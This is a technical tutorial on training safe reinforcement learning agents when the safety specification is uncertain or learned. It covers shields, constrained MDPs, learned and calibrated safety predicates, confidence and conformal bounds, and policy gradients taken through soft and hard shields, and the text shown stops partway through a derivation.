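# Training safe reinforcement learning policies when the safety specification is uncertain or learned

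## The training problem and its parts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision or an overflowing tank, both during training and after deployment. This is difficult during training because the agent learns what an action does by trying it.

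*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into three families. Reward shaping changes the reward so that unsafe actions earn less. Constraints add a separate cost function and limit its value. Shielding blocks unsafe actions when the agent tries to choose them. All three need a way to tell safe behavior from unsafe behavior, which in a real system may rely on noisy sensors, be learned from limited data or omit a danger altogether.

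### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

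A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor, and the usual aim of training is to make its expected value as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

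When a neural network produces the policy, training means adjusting the network's weights, θ. Policy gradient methods estimate which small change in the weights would raise the expected return fastest, make that change, gather fresh experience and repeat. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write the general form as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

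The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. Ψ is an estimate of the return associated with that action, and it sets how far to move. A high Ψ moves the weights further than a low one, and a negative Ψ moves them in the opposite direction. The expectation is an average over what happens when the agent follows its own policy, so in practice the algorithm runs the policy, records the results and averages them.

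This formula accounts for safety only if the reward reflects it. The formula also assumes that the policy inside the logarithm chose the actions. A component that changes actions before they reach the environment can break that assumption.

### A ceiling on expected cost

One way to bring safety in is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each state and action a cost c(s,a) alongside the reward. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

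$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where d is a budget that the designer chooses. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe this as the prevalent formalism in the field. A common way to solve it is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight (the Lagrange multiplier, λ) that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

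The constraint applies to an average. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies a budget of 0.1 crashes per episode. This is the wrong requirement for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors can be irreversibly damaged if they exceed a torque limit even once, so the limit has to hold at every step. Such requirements are hard to learn from penalties, and according to the survey, designers often enforce them with an external filter.

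### The safety predicate and the shield

Any such filter needs a safety predicate, meaning a rule or learned model that judges whether taking action a in state s is safe. A yes-or-no predicate is the simplest kind. A probabilistic one returns P(safe|s,a), a number between 0 and 1. In a driving example from Yang and colleagues, sensors put the chance of an obstacle in front of the car at 0.8, and a rule gives accelerating towards an obstacle a 0.9 chance of ending in a crash. Accelerating therefore has a crash probability of 0.72, and P(safe|s,a) is 0.28. Averaging over the actions a policy might take gives what Yang and colleagues call policy safety:

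$$P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

These numbers are the predicate's estimates, and the true probability of an accident may differ. A violation is a breach that occurs in the environment, whether or not the predicate predicted it.

A shield sits between the policy and the environment and uses the predicate to block, replace or reweight actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) presents the classical design. An engineer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events such as "the level always stays below 100 litres". The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment picks each observation, the agent picks each action, and the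 agent loses if an unsafe state ever occurs. Solving the game yields the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, however the environment behaves. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is one of those states.

Their water-tank example shows what the game adds to a check of the current state. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres while nothing drains.

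In a longer 2017 version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe action. In the replacement design, the shield has to stay on after training because the policy may still pick unsafe actions.

The proof guarantees that the system will meet the specification as long as the environment does nothing that the abstraction rules out. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, three seconds would add nine litres, and a shield that still permits opening the valve at 93 would permit an overflow. A mistake in the specification can cause the same failure, because the shield enforces whatever the engineer wrote. Könighofer and colleagues, including two members of the 2018 team, list among their key points that the guarantees are "always relative to the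 world model".

The 2018 experiments mostly test the favourable case. Shielded agents learned better than unshielded ones in all four domains tested. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. But the designers knew these small simulated worlds well, and the paper describes the abstraction for the grid worlds as precise.

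Worst-case shields can also be too strict to use, because they block actions that could lead to a violation, however unlikely it is. Newer tools therefore let the designer set a risk threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) computes the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it falls back on the least risky action.

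Limiting the risk of each action does not cap the total risk, though. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action and one with a 0.1 chance of disaster. A shield that checks each action separately against a threshold of 0.1 will allow the dangerous one every time, and an agent that always takes it has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, probability of disaster. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that a shield that caps the total probability must sometimes interfere with an agent that was already within the cap.

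### A one-state example

A small problem illustrates most of what follows. It has one state and the agent makes one choice, so the return equals the reward. The cautious action earns 1 and the risky action earns 10, whether or not harm results.

| Action | Reward | P(safe) | Probability under the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Risky | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The base policy, which is the network's action probabilities before any shield acts, is an even split between the two actions. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, and its policy safety is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

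More generally, if the policy takes the risky action with probability p, the expected reward is 1 + 9p and the policy safety is 1 − 0.7p. An ordinary policy gradient optimizes only the reward, so it raises p towards 1, where the agent earns 10 and has a 0.3 chance of being safe according to the predicate. A constrained version that allows at most 0.1 expected violations would stop at p = 1/7, for an expected reward of about 2.29, provided that the 0.3 is accurate. The classical shield cannot use a probability such as 0.3 until someone decides whether it counts as safe.

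### Where the predicate goes wrong

The same 0.3 could have come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

Sometimes the safety rule is right but its inputs are noisy. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies systems such as an aircraft that taxis using a camera. It assumes that the designer knows exactly how the aircraft moves and has a shield that would work if the agent could see its true position, but that a neural network sometimes misreads the image. The method estimates how often this happens from labelled examples and puts a confidence interval around each error rate. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under every interpretation of the situation that the intervals allow. The guarantee depends on the true error rates lying inside the intervals, and they may fall outside when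 conditions differ from those in the labelled data.

In other systems the rule itself is learned from data. An engineer who does not know how the environment behaves can estimate the transition probabilities from experience and build a shield on the estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields built on single best estimates violated the safety requirement. Its method learns a range for each probability and builds a shield that meets the requirement across the whole range. The width of such a range depends heavily on the sample size. If the 0.3 in the example came from ten trials of the risky action, three of them safe, a standard 95% interval for the true probability would run from about 0.07 to 0.65. A thousand trials with the same proportion would narrow it to roughly 0.27 to 0.33.

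A safety rule can also be wrong or incomplete, which neither better sensors nor more readings from them will fix. Yang and colleagues found this in a simulated car-racing task where the car had to stay off the grass. The safety sensors reported where the grass was, but the rule did not account for the car's inertia, so an action could pass the check and still carry the car off the track. With perfect sensors, an agent behind a conventional yes-or-no shield committed 18% more violations than an agent with no shield. This is troubling because the shield was working as designed, though the exact figure should not carry much weight, since it comes from one task with five training runs per method.

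A real system can have all of these faults at once, and the number P(safe|s,a) does not reveal which of them produced it.

### The order of the work

Training such an agent starts with the predicate, since every later step relies on it, and with measuring how often and in which direction it errs. The designer then chooses a shield and decides how the policy gradient should account for it. Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), the method of Yang and colleagues, computes the gradient for the shielded policy. The agent can still be rewarded for unsafe behaviour, so the designer adds a loss that penalises unsafe policies and sets its weight relative to the reward. A predicate that looks only one step ahead may need a longer horizon, and violations during training may show that the predicate needs correcting. Finally, the designer has to test the trained policy by counting actual violations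 in the environment, because a policy can score well on a faulty predicate and still crash.

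## Building the safety predicate and measuring its errors

A designer can write the safety predicate as a set of rules, train it on recorded violations, infer it from experts' behaviour, or fit it to people's judgements of what looks safe. The choice depends mostly on what information the designer has. None of these methods yields a predicate that is right everywhere.

### Rules over neural sensors

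When people can state what makes an action dangerous, they can write those rules by hand and use a neural network only for perception. Yang and colleagues do this in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. A ProbLog program contains facts, each with a probability, and clauses, which state what follows from what. In their driving example, one fact gives a 0.8 chance of an obstacle in front, and a clause about accelerating gives a 0.9 chance of a crash. Another clause defines "safe" as the absence of a crash.

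Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world, w. If fact fᵢ has probability pᵢ, the probability of a world is

$$P(w) = \prod_{f_i \in w} p_i \prod_{f_i \notin w} (1-p_i)$$

and the probability of "safe" is the total for all the worlds in which it holds. If the car accelerates, the safe worlds are those with no obstacle (probability 0.2) and those with an obstacle but no crash (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). They add up to P(safe|accelerate) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, as before.

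Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the facts are independent, and ProbLog treats them as independent. In the same example, the probability of an obstacle is 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. If the two obstacles are independent, the probability that both sides are blocked is 0.1. It rises to 0.2 if the right is always blocked when the left is, and falls to 0 if the two obstacles never occur together. A designer who knows of a common cause, such as roadworks, can add it as a separate fact with clauses that link it to both sides. Sensor errors can also share a cause, such as glare that blinds the detectors on both sides at once.

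The probabilities of the facts come from neural networks. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 3,000 randomly generated images for two grid games and 2,000 for the car-racing task, then froze them before reinforcement learning began. This approach has the considerable advantage of needing labelled images but no accidents. They chose the amount of training data to get above 99% accuracy on 100 validation images, but 100 images are too few to establish accuracy that high. Even if a network got all 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 96.4%, because a network that accurate would get a perfect score about one time in forty.

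Besides ignoring the car's inertia, the car-racing rules leave out some arrangements of grass. They prohibit steering left or accelerating when there is grass on the left but not on the right, and a matching rule covers the other side. If there is grass on both sides, neither rule applies and every action counts as safe. The program also has a sensor for grass in front, but no rule uses it. Testing the sensors' accuracy would miss both gaps, which would show up only in a test of the whole predicate against what happens to the car.

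### Classifiers trained on violations

Noticing that something has gone wrong is often easier than labeling everything a sensor should have detected. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a predicate with violations as the only labels. The designer still supplies yes-or-no statements about the state, constraints on which statements can be true together, and a precondition for each action.

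One task is a small Sudoku puzzle that the agent sees as a picture of handwritten digits. The precondition for writing a 1 in a cell is that its row and column contain no other 1. The network is not given the digits on the board. It outputs a probability for each description of the board through a logical circuit that assigns zero probability to impossible ones, such as those with two digits in one cell. The probabilities of the descriptions that satisfy an action's precondition add up to P̂(a|s), the estimated probability that the action is allowed.

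After the agent acts, the label y is 1 if neither the old state nor the new one violates the constraints, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log \hat P(a\mid s) + (1-y)\log(1-\hat P(a\mid s))\,\big]$$

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the action turns out to be a violation, an estimated 0.6 probability that it was safe gives a loss of 0.92, and an estimate of 0.99 gives 4.6.

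Han and colleagues report that on the largest picture Sudoku, 5 by 5, their method violated the rules in 2.5% of training episodes, against 53.7% for PLPG and 100% for a standard algorithm with no safety component. Much of the benefit seems to come from the logic, because the agent's performance became highly unstable when they replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network. However, the rules of Sudoku are exact and complete, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect constraints to future work.

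This kind of predicate needs violations to learn from. Han and colleagues saw more violations early in training, before the predicate had learned to recognise them, and in a physical system each one could mean a damaged machine. The data the agent collects is also biased. If the predicate wrongly judges an action unsafe and the shield blocks it, the agent never tries the action and never gets the label that would correct the mistake. Misses, where the predicate judges an unsafe action safe, tend to be corrected because the agent takes the action and a violation follows.

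### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Experts usually know more about safety than they can write down, and their behaviour reveals some of that knowledge. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the task of inferring, from demonstrations, the implicit constraints that experts follow (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Similarly, if a delivery driver wants to arrive quickly but always takes the long way round a field, something probably rules out the direct route.

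One version, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts, alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. It then trains a classifier c to tell the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; J(\hat\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)$$

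Here π̂ is the learned policy, π_E is the expert's, and J(π,c) is the total score that c gives to the states π visits. A high score marks states that the learner enters for reward and the expert avoids. The next policy must stay out of these states, and the process repeats.

This requires exploring the shortcuts, which is awkward for a safety method. Many methods let the learner explore them in the environment. ICSDICE, an earlier method that works from a fixed dataset, avoids new exploration but needs recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead generates the shortcuts in a dynamics model fitted to the expert's recordings. It starts from a state the expert visited, perturbs the expert's actions slightly and simulates the result. It keeps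 the simulated paths that would have earned more reward than the expert's and trains the constraint to mark them as unsafe.

The method's justification assumes that the reward is known and that the expert has found the best path that satisfies the constraint. Any path from the same state that earns more, counting the best reward still available afterwards, must then violate the constraint somewhere, since otherwise the expert would have taken it. If the driver avoids the direct route because it is ugly, and the reward omits scenery, the method will infer a prohibition that does not exist. It will make the same mistake if the expert overlooked a good route.

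In four simulated mazes, the inferred unsafe region had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true one (the area in both regions divided by the area in either), against 0.425 for ICSDICE. The evaluation marked the worst-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, so these figures measure how well each method ranks positions and give little evidence of where it would set the threshold itself. When Zhang and colleagues planned routes with the learned constraints, 4% to 9% of time steps still violated the true constraint, against 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the route-following controller, which cut corners in three of the mazes even when it had the true map.

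On simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE, using the 50,000 recorded expert steps but none of the 200,000 steps from other policies. One robot, BlockedAnt, still spent about 15 of every 1,000 steps in violation.

A separate experiment on BlockedAnt shows why the direction of an error matters. The true constraint was a wall at position −3, with the safe area to its right. Using the known form of the constraint, Zhang and colleagues' method put the wall at −2.05, while a version of ICSDICE put it at −3.99. Both estimates are off by about one unit, but Zhang and colleagues' estimate excludes safe ground, while the ICSDICE estimate counts unsafe ground as safe.

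These methods output a score whose sign separates safe from unsafe, so a designer who wants P(safe|s,a) still has to convert the score into a probability.

### Human judgements of safety

People can recognise some dangers that neither rules nor demonstrations capture. A designer can show them recordings of the agent, ask which of two is more dangerous, and train a cost model on the answers. A common choice gives each recording a cost C and models the chance that people judge A more dangerous than B as

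$$P(A \text{ more dangerous than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(A)-C(B))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between costs, so adding 5 to every cost changes none of the predictions. Comparisons alone can therefore rank recordings by danger, but they can't set the threshold at which danger becomes unacceptable. To set that threshold, people also have to label some individual recordings as safe or unsafe. Some language model developers train cost models this way.

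People who judge safety from a recording may miss a hazard it does not show, such as an overheating motor, and may object to movements that look alarming but harm nothing. If seven out of ten viewers call an action safe, the probability of an accident could still be much higher or lower than 0.3, because 0.7 is only the share of viewers who approve of the action.

### False alarms, misses and calibration

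A predicate can pass an unsafe action (a miss) or flag a safe one (a false alarm). Misses can lead to violations, while false alarms reduce reward and can leave the agent with no permitted action. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe actions that the predicate flags, and specificity is the share of safe actions that it passes.

Suppose that 1% of the actions an agent proposes are unsafe and the detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are unsafe. The detector catches 99 of them and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 safe actions, which is another 99. Half of its alarms are therefore false:

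$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = 0.5$$

The share of alarms that are false rises as the agent improves. If training reduces unsafe proposals to 0.1% of all proposals, about 91% of alarms are false, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

Small error rates also accumulate over time. In the two grid games of Yang and colleagues, an episode can last 200 steps. If a sensor is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it makes at least one error in 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of full-length episodes. With four such sensors, over 99.9% of these episodes contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, because a network that misreads one frame will probably misread the next, which is nearly identical. Clustering lowers the chance that an episode contains any error, but the average stays at two errors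 per sensor in a full-length episode, and a false reading that lasts several steps may be more dangerous than a momentary one. Many errors are still harmless, since an accident also requires a nearby hazard and an agent that moves towards it.

If the predicate outputs probabilities, the designer should also check its calibration. When a predicate is calibrated, 90% of the actions it gives a 0.9 chance of being safe turn out to be safe. The usual check is a reliability table, which groups actions by predicted probability and compares that probability with the fraction of each group that was safe. The numbers below are invented.

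| Average P(safe) predicted | Actions tested | Turned out safe | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.93–0.96 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.12–0.74 |

The bottom row has the largest gap between prediction and outcome, but ten actions are too few to conclude anything from it. The top row is worrying because the predicate implies that 2% of these actions are unsafe, the true figure is about 5%, and these are the actions a shield is most likely to let through. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines this kind of grouping with confidence intervals to give a network's outputs a provable guarantee, and applies the method to a network that predicts from images whether an action is safe.

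A predicate can be calibrated and still fail to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. If 1% of actions are unsafe, a predicate that gives every action a 0.99 probability of being safe is perfectly calibrated. A calibrated predicate can also become miscalibrated when the policy changes. In the base-rate example, a flagged action has a 0.5 chance of being safe under the first policy and about a 0.91 chance under the improved one. A reliability table made with an early policy may therefore be out of date by the end of training. Sensitivity and specificity change less, provided that the agent meets the same kinds of safe and unsafe situations as before.

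### Randomness and ignorance

A predicted safety probability of 0.7 can reflect either randomness in the outcome or a lack of training data. On an icy road, the same manoeuvre may succeed seven times out of ten no matter how well the designer understands it. But if the training data included no roads of this kind, 0.7 is little more than a guess. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty.

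One way to separate them is to train an ensemble, which is a set of networks that differ in their starting weights or in the samples of data they learn from. If m networks give probabilities p₁ to p_m with average p̄, the total uncertainty about whether the action is safe splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right estimates the randomness, and the second measures how much the networks disagree. Five networks that all output 0.7 give 0.21 + 0. Five networks that output 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 have the same average but give 0.05 + 0.16. Most of the uncertainty in the second case comes from disagreement, so more labelled examples of that situation would probably help.

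Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. The networks usually share a design and most of their training data, so if the data contain no examples of black ice, all five may be confident and wrong. An ensemble does not guarantee how often the true value lies within the spread of its predictions.

### Using a lower bound in place of the estimate

Confidence intervals do offer such a guarantee, under stated conditions. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which rely only on counts. If k out of n labelled images of a position produce a certain reading, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which k or more such readings would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. The intervals must be wider if a designer needs many of them to contain the true rates at once. A system with 16 positions and 16 possible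 readings has 256 rates to estimate. If the designer wants to be 95% sure that all the intervals are correct, without assuming anything about how their errors relate, each one may fail only about 0.02% of the time.

Their small worked example shows how a lower bound can change a decision. An agent is in one of two positions, and an action is safe only in the first. The agent's previous readings put the probability of the first position between 0.4 and 0.6. It now gets a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in the first position and 20% to 40% of the time in the second. Bayes' rule with the midpoints of these ranges gives a 0.73 chance that the action is safe. The least favourable values give

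$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

A shield that requires 0.6 would allow the action on the estimate and block it on the bound.

Conformal prediction bounds error differently, by replacing a network's single best guess with a set of guesses that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the simplest form, the set contains every answer for which the network's confidence is above a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen using labelled images that the network has not trained on, so that the set includes the true answer 95% of the time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. Its shield allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

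When the sets of possible positions had 95% coverage, the robot completed its run more often than when its shield used only the single best position estimate. At 99% and 99.5% coverage, the sets were so large that often no action was safe for every position in them, and the robot got stuck.

The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the later ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix of situations. Scarbro and colleagues collected images with their robot at random positions, but a shielded policy visits some positions much more than others. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded policy and repeating the process, but leave this to future work. The 95% coverage is also an average over situations, so a predictor could reach it with perfect coverage in the middle of the taxiway and poor coverage at the edges, where errors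 matter most. Scarbro and Mangal's per-position rates remain valid when the policy changes, because a new policy changes how often the aircraft is in each position but not how likely each camera reading is there. A change in lighting would invalidate both the coverage guarantee and the per-position rates.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared the two approaches on simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps, each at its most cautious setting.

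| Method | Runs that failed | Runs that got stuck | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval bounds | 32% | 46% | 22% |

Neither is close to acceptable for an aircraft. With settings that favoured completing the run, a simpler shield that used point estimates and tracked past readings did best, at 38%, compared with 25% for the conformal shield. The interval method's formal guarantee is also weak over long runs. If every action has at least a 0.95 chance of keeping the aircraft safe, the guaranteed chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

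This much caution has significant drawbacks, so a designer should use the lower bound only when needed. If the aim is to minimise the expected number of violations, and the estimate is an unbiased average over what the designer does not know, the designer should use the estimate. The lower bound makes more sense when a single violation is intolerable, when the designer has to certify a minimum level of safety, or when there is little data on an action.

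A lower bound is also preferable during reinforcement learning. An agent that searches for reward will tend to find actions whose safety the predicate overestimates, because the shield fails to stop those that are rewarding. The estimate may therefore be unbiased over all actions but too optimistic about the ones the agent chooses. A lower bound offsets some of this optimism, provided that the agent has a safe fallback, such as stopping, when no action passes.

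## Choosing a shield and taking the policy gradient through it

A shield uses the predicate's evaluation of an action to change what the agent does. Most shields use one of five designs. Soft reweighting uses probabilities, while the other four either allow or forbid each action.

| Shield | What the predicate must supply | If no action passes | Gradient for the network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
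| Masking | A yes or no for every action | Nothing is left to choose, so the designer must add a fallback | Exact |
| Rejection sampling | A yes or no for each action drawn | The agent redraws forever unless the designer sets a limit | Exact, but only with a verdict on every action or a record of the rejected ones |
| Replacement | A yes or no for the proposed action, plus a safe backup | The backup runs | Exact for the proposed action, if the backup ignores the weights |
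| Projection | The boundary of the safe set and a distance between actions | The search for the nearest safe action has no solution | Passes along the boundary but not across it |
| Soft reweighting | A probability for every action | The formula fails if every probability is 0, and otherwise the agent acts anyway | Exact |

### How the hard shields work

A policy network usually gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Before this step, a mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, which makes their probabilities practically zero. If the mask forbids every action, all the scores are equal and softmax gives every action the same probability. This raises no error, so the program has to check for it explicitly.

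*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four equally likely actions, one of them forbidden. If the agent takes an allowed action without a mask, the gradient of that action's log-probability is 0.75 for its own score and −0.25 for each of the other three. With the mask, the gradient is 0.67 for the action taken, −0.33 for each of the other two allowed actions and 0 for the forbidden one. Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask is the true policy gradient of the masked policy.

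Rejection sampling draws actions from the base policy until the shield allows one. This produces the same action distribution as masking but can be slow. If the allowed actions have a total probability of 1%, the agent needs 100 draws on average.

Yang and colleagues argue for a soft shield on the grounds that rejection-based shields are not differentiable. This is true of the shield's yes-or-no verdict, which a small change in a sensor reading either leaves the same or flips. But the policy's weights do not affect the verdict, and Huang and Ontañón's proof shows that the shielded probabilities vary smoothly with the weights when the set of allowed actions is fixed. The obstacle is that rejection sampling checks only the actions it draws, while the formula needs the total probability of all the allowed actions.

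Replacement swaps a rejected action for a backup. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of backup: a random choice among the verified actions, and a fail-safe controller. The controller is the only option when there is no time to compute the whole safe set. As in the classical shield, the predicate that verifies actions relies on a model of everything the environment might do, and accepts an action only if a safe one will always be available afterwards. It may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one, which cannot be guaranteed for a learned predicate.

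The policy gradient is simple with a replacement shield because the designer can treat the shield as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the shield executes either that action or a backup, and the algorithm credits the reward to the proposal. This is valid as long as the backup does not depend on the network's weights. The algorithm must record the proposed action because the policy gradient formula would not hold if the reward were credited to the backup.

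Projection runs the safe action closest to the proposed one, which suits continuous actions such as steering angles. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a safety layer by Dalal and colleagues that uses projection to keep robot torques within their limits. If the limit is 10, proposals of 12 and 15 both become 10. A small change to either proposal doesn't affect the outcome, so the network gets no signal about which was closer to being safe. Discrete actions often have no sensible distance between them, so projection may not apply to them.

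Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved training further. These results are encouraging for the simplest design, but they come from two small control problems with verified predicates and provide little evidence about how shields perform with noisy predicates.

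### The soft shield

A soft shield multiplies each action's probability by the predicate's estimate that it is safe, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)}$$

By Bayes' rule, π+ is the base policy's distribution over actions given that the action is safe. In the two-action example, the risky action's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.23. Policy safety rises from 0.65 to 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.84, and the expected reward falls from 5.5 to about 3.1.

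Yang and colleagues prove that π+ is always at least as safe as π by the predicate's own measure. A version of the proof that uses the variance also gives the size of the improvement. Let X be the value of P(safe|s,a) when the base policy chooses a. Then P_π(safe|s) is the mean of X, and

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]}$$

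A variance is never negative, so the shield cannot reduce the policy's safety. In the example, the variance is 0.1225 and the gain is 0.1225 / 0.65 = 0.19. If every action is equally safe, the variance is zero and the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

By the same algebra, if T is the true probability that the chosen action is safe, shielding changes the average of T by Cov(X,T) / E[X], where Cov is the covariance. The shield therefore helps in a given state if the predicate tends to give higher probabilities to the actions that really are safer, even if those probabilities are not calibrated. If the predicate had swapped the two actions' probabilities, so that the cautious action was really safe 30% of the time and the risky one always, the shield would reduce true safety from 0.65 to 0.46.

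Because of the division, a soft shield responds only to relative safety. Safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.27 for two actions produce the same policy as estimates of 0.1 and 0.03, although in the second case either action would probably end in harm. A designer who wants the agent to stop when every option is bad has to add a separate rule, such as a fallback that takes over when P_π+(safe|s) falls below a limit.

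### The shielded policy gradient

To train the shielded policy, we need the gradient of log π+. Taking logarithms of the definition gives

$$\log \pi^+(a\mid s) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \log P(\text{safe}\mid s,a) - \log P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

If the predicate stays fixed while the policy trains, the middle term does not depend on the policy's weights and drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

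The last term does depend on the weights, because P_π averages over the base policy. Yang and colleagues use log π+ in the usual formula and call the result the shielded policy gradient.

In a softmax network, the soft shield amounts to adding log P(safe|s,a) to each action's score. A safety estimate of 0.3 subtracts about 1.2 from the score, and an estimate of 0 subtracts infinity, which masks the action. A hard mask is a special case of the soft shield, so the same gradient formula covers both.

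We can check this numerically by fixing the cautious action's score at 0 and differentiating with respect to the risky action's score, also at 0. If the agent takes the risky action, the gradient of log π is 0.5 and the gradient of log P_π is −0.27. The shielded gradient is their difference, 0.77. This matches the softmax rule that the gradient for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, here 1 − 0.23.

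### When the algorithm differentiates the wrong policy

It is easy to let the shield choose the actions and then run an unmodified learning algorithm, which differentiates log π. In a single state, the average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[\Psi\,\nabla\log\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[\Psi\,\nabla\log\pi^+] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[\Psi]\;\nabla\log P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

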